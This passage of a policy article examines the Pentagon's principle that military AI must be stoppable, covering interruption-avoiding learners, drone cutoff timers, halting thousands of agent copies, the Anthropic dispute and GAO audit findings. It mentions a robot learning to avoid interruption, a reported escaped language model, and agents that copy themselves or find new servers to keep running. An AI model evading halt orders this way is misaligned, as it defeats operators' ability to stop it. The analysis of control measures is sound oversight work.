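The robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator wanted the boxes from outside. The operator's use of the switch has changed what the robot does, even though the robot has not tampered with the switch. The same process could teach a military system to avoid places or actions that tend to bring a halt order. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid this problem because they estimate the value of an action as if the interruptions had not happened. With such a method, fetching the boxes would keep its value of 100 points, and the robot would go on doing it.

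This result applies to programs that learn from rewards over many trials. A language model given a task may work around an obstacle it has never encountered, as OpenAI's escaped model did in September 2026. Adjusting its record of past interruptions would not prevent that.

The board admitted that safe interruption was "no easy task" for systems that keep learning. It also concluded that if operators can see that fully deploying a system may lead to unintended harm, the department "should not use that system". The Pentagon left this conclusion out of the text it adopted.

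### A drone out of contact

A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive a halt order, so its cutoff has to be automatic. The Arms Control Association had urged the board to require an automatic cutoff for every autonomous system that loses contact with its operators. The rule would be easy to test, since a tester only has to jam the link and see whether the drone stops. But an enemy could also jam the link, and a cheap jammer would stop every drone within its range.

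A timer is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a drone can attack one target every 10 minutes and loses its authority to fire after 30 minutes without contact. It can make about three attacks that nobody can stop, and a group of 50 drones can make about 150. Commanders can shorten the timer where there are many civilians and lengthen it over open sea. When the timer runs out, the drone could disengage rather than deactivate, flying home without firing.

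A timer limits the damage a drone can do but does not detect whether something has gone wrong. It stops the drone after 30 minutes whether the drone is working well or attacking ambulances.

A drone with such a timer would satisfy the board's wording, which allowed automated disengagement. The Pentagon's wording is less clear about what it requires. One program office could decide that a radio command is enough, because it can disengage the drone whenever the link works. Another could decide that the drone also needs a cutoff for when the link fails. Both could say they had followed the principle, but only the second would have dealt with a lost link, the most likely problem in a war against an enemy with jammers.

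### An agent with thousands of copies

Medin expected the hardest cases to be in cyber operations, where the Pentagon cannot limit a system's reach as it can in the physical world and linked systems may have consequences that are hard to understand. Software agents add another difficulty because one program may be running in thousands of places at once.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 copies, and a halt order has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, 10 copies will keep running. If the failures are independent, the chance that every copy stops is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, the halt order could fail only about once in a million tries. If the agent can also start new copies, 10 survivors that double every minute would number more than 10,000 again within 10 minutes.

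It makes more sense to cut off something that all the copies need, such as the server that runs the model or the passwords that give them network access. One action can then stop every copy, so a shared dependence is useful here, whereas a shared flaw was a danger in missile defense. This works only if the copies can't replace what is cut off, and an agent with internet access may be able to find another server.

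A single switch that shuts down every AI agent would also stop work that should continue. The Department of War plans to give leading AI models to all three million of its military and civilian personnel through a project called GenAI.mil. An official who suspected a problem with one group of agents would hesitate to shut down a server that the whole department relied on. If each task had its own credentials and someone kept a list of the tasks, the official could stop one task at a time.

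These choices will soon matter in combat. Another project in the January 2026 strategy, Agent Network, is meant to develop agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered modular designs with open interfaces, so that the department can replace components as fast as companies improve them. He did not ask for a separate supervisor, but engineers could use the same interfaces to attach one that would stay in place when the model changes. Testers then wouldn't have to start from nothing each time, which would suit a department that wants new models within 30 days.

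### From five principles to 64 lines of effort

The Joint AI Center was supposed to turn the principles into practice and hired an ethicist to help. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the principles in a memo and set out six "tenets" for carrying them out under the name Responsible AI. The tenets covered governance, troops' trust in AI, the development and purchase of AI, the checking of requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. In 2022 the department divided them into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office.

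The principles describe what an AI system must be able to do, while the tenets mostly describe what the organization must do. Some focus on the organization was unavoidable, because someone has to be assigned to test an off switch before it can be tested. But an office can complete a line of effort without making any system easier to stop. According to GAO, one of the first that officials completed was for each part of the department to designate or hire someone to lead its Responsible AI work.

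Officials had justified the program partly by its contribution to speed, so it is easy to neglect once their superiors decide they can have speed without it.

### A new meaning for "responsible"

The Responsible AI section of Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, the Department of War rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

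Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" the strategy aims to remove. Hegseth's list of blockers does not include it, although the list ends with a catch-all for other policies that slow fielding. He kept the term but changed what it requires. Until then, Responsible AI had mostly required the Pentagon to test its systems, understand them and be able to stop them. The new requirements mostly restrict what suppliers may do.

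The two meanings are compatible in principle, since a contract that allows any lawful use does not prevent engineers from fitting an off switch. But requiring lawful use does not guarantee an off switch, because the law of war restricts whom a commander may attack and does not generally require that a weapon be stoppable. The board also started from the law of war, but it proposed extra principles because it thought AI's "unique characteristics and fragilities" called for them.

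### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy soon led to a dispute with one supplier, Anthropic. The company was willing to sell its model Claude for most military work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and Hegseth labeled it a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

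Officials said they had no interest in either excluded use and that the law already governed both. They objected to a private company having a say. They argued that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military operations, and that a commander in the middle of one should not have to wonder whether a supplier will object. The argument was especially strong at the time because the Pentagon had authorized only one company to supply frontier models for its most highly classified networks.

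Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. It also said that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from records the government may legally buy. It considered the label an abuse of a power Congress had created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

The Pentagon is right that a company's terms of service are a poor place to decide how a democracy fights. Companies can change their terms when business requires it, and a rival may offer the same capability without the limits. But these are reasons for Congress or the Pentagon to write the limits themselves, and "any lawful use" sets no limits on uses the law has not yet addressed. Testers could check Anthropic's claim about reliability, but the Pentagon's own testing manual acknowledged in 2024 that it had no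 procedures for generative AI.

The label is harder to defend than the demand because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and the Pentagon did. On May 1 it raised the number of authorized companies from one to eight, as Kane and Chaudhry report, so within about two months it no longer depended on Anthropic's consent. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and the Pentagon declined to comment.

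A usage limit rules out a use beforehand, while an off switch deals with a permitted use that goes wrong. Both were at issue when officials raised the possibility that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. Anthropic told the court that it could not disable the model once the military was running it. If so, only the Pentagon can stop Claude on the Pentagon's networks, provided it has the staff and tools to do so.

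### What the auditors found

GAO published its report on Responsible AI on October 14, 2026. Officials told its auditors that the department had 378 AI use cases as of February. A use case is a situation in which the department uses AI, such as automatic target recognition, so the figure does not show how many copies of a system are running.

The division that supports Responsible AI across the department had authority to fill 10 posts, including one for an ethicist, but had filled three in February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That is 126 use cases for each person. The ratio overstates the shortage because the military services and agencies are supposed to do most of the work, while the division mainly provides guidance. Officials did not expect to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

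The services were also getting little help from one another. Bot Mutiny, summarizing GAO, reports that the council through which they were meant to share problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. In April 2026, when the plan was roughly four years old, 29 of its 64 lines of effort (about 45 percent) were incomplete.

GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one use case each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data and algorithms, and the Marine Corps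 said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems.

GAO acknowledged that ten cases out of 378 cannot show how common these gaps are. The three uncertain answers still matter a good deal for the governable principle, because the ability to stop a system is useless if nobody is watching for a reason to stop it. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, and the department agreed to both. Neither step would establish how many of the 378 uses have a working way to halt the system, which is the figure needed to judge whether the Pentagon is keeping its 2020 promise.

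### Whether the 2020 principles remain in force

The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI appear to remain in force, although the strategy does not mention them. No published order has canceled Esper's memo, and in October 2026 GAO still defined Responsible AI as the department's way of carrying out the principles. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 includes them, so they also apply to autonomous weapons through a standing order. A department instruction on public affairs, which cites an executive order from January 2025, repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" from the first principle.

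The principles are still in a weak position. Hegseth told the department's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy, so officials now have to interpret the principles in light of it. The directive is under revision on the President's orders. The DIB had anticipated some of this. The first of its 12 recommendations was for formal policies that would "ensure the lasting nature" of the principles, but outside weapons they still rest mainly on memos.

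The governable principle is easy to set aside because it is in a memo rather than a statute, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement. A program manager with a promising AI agent that nobody can reliably halt could apply for a waiver at the board's next monthly meeting.
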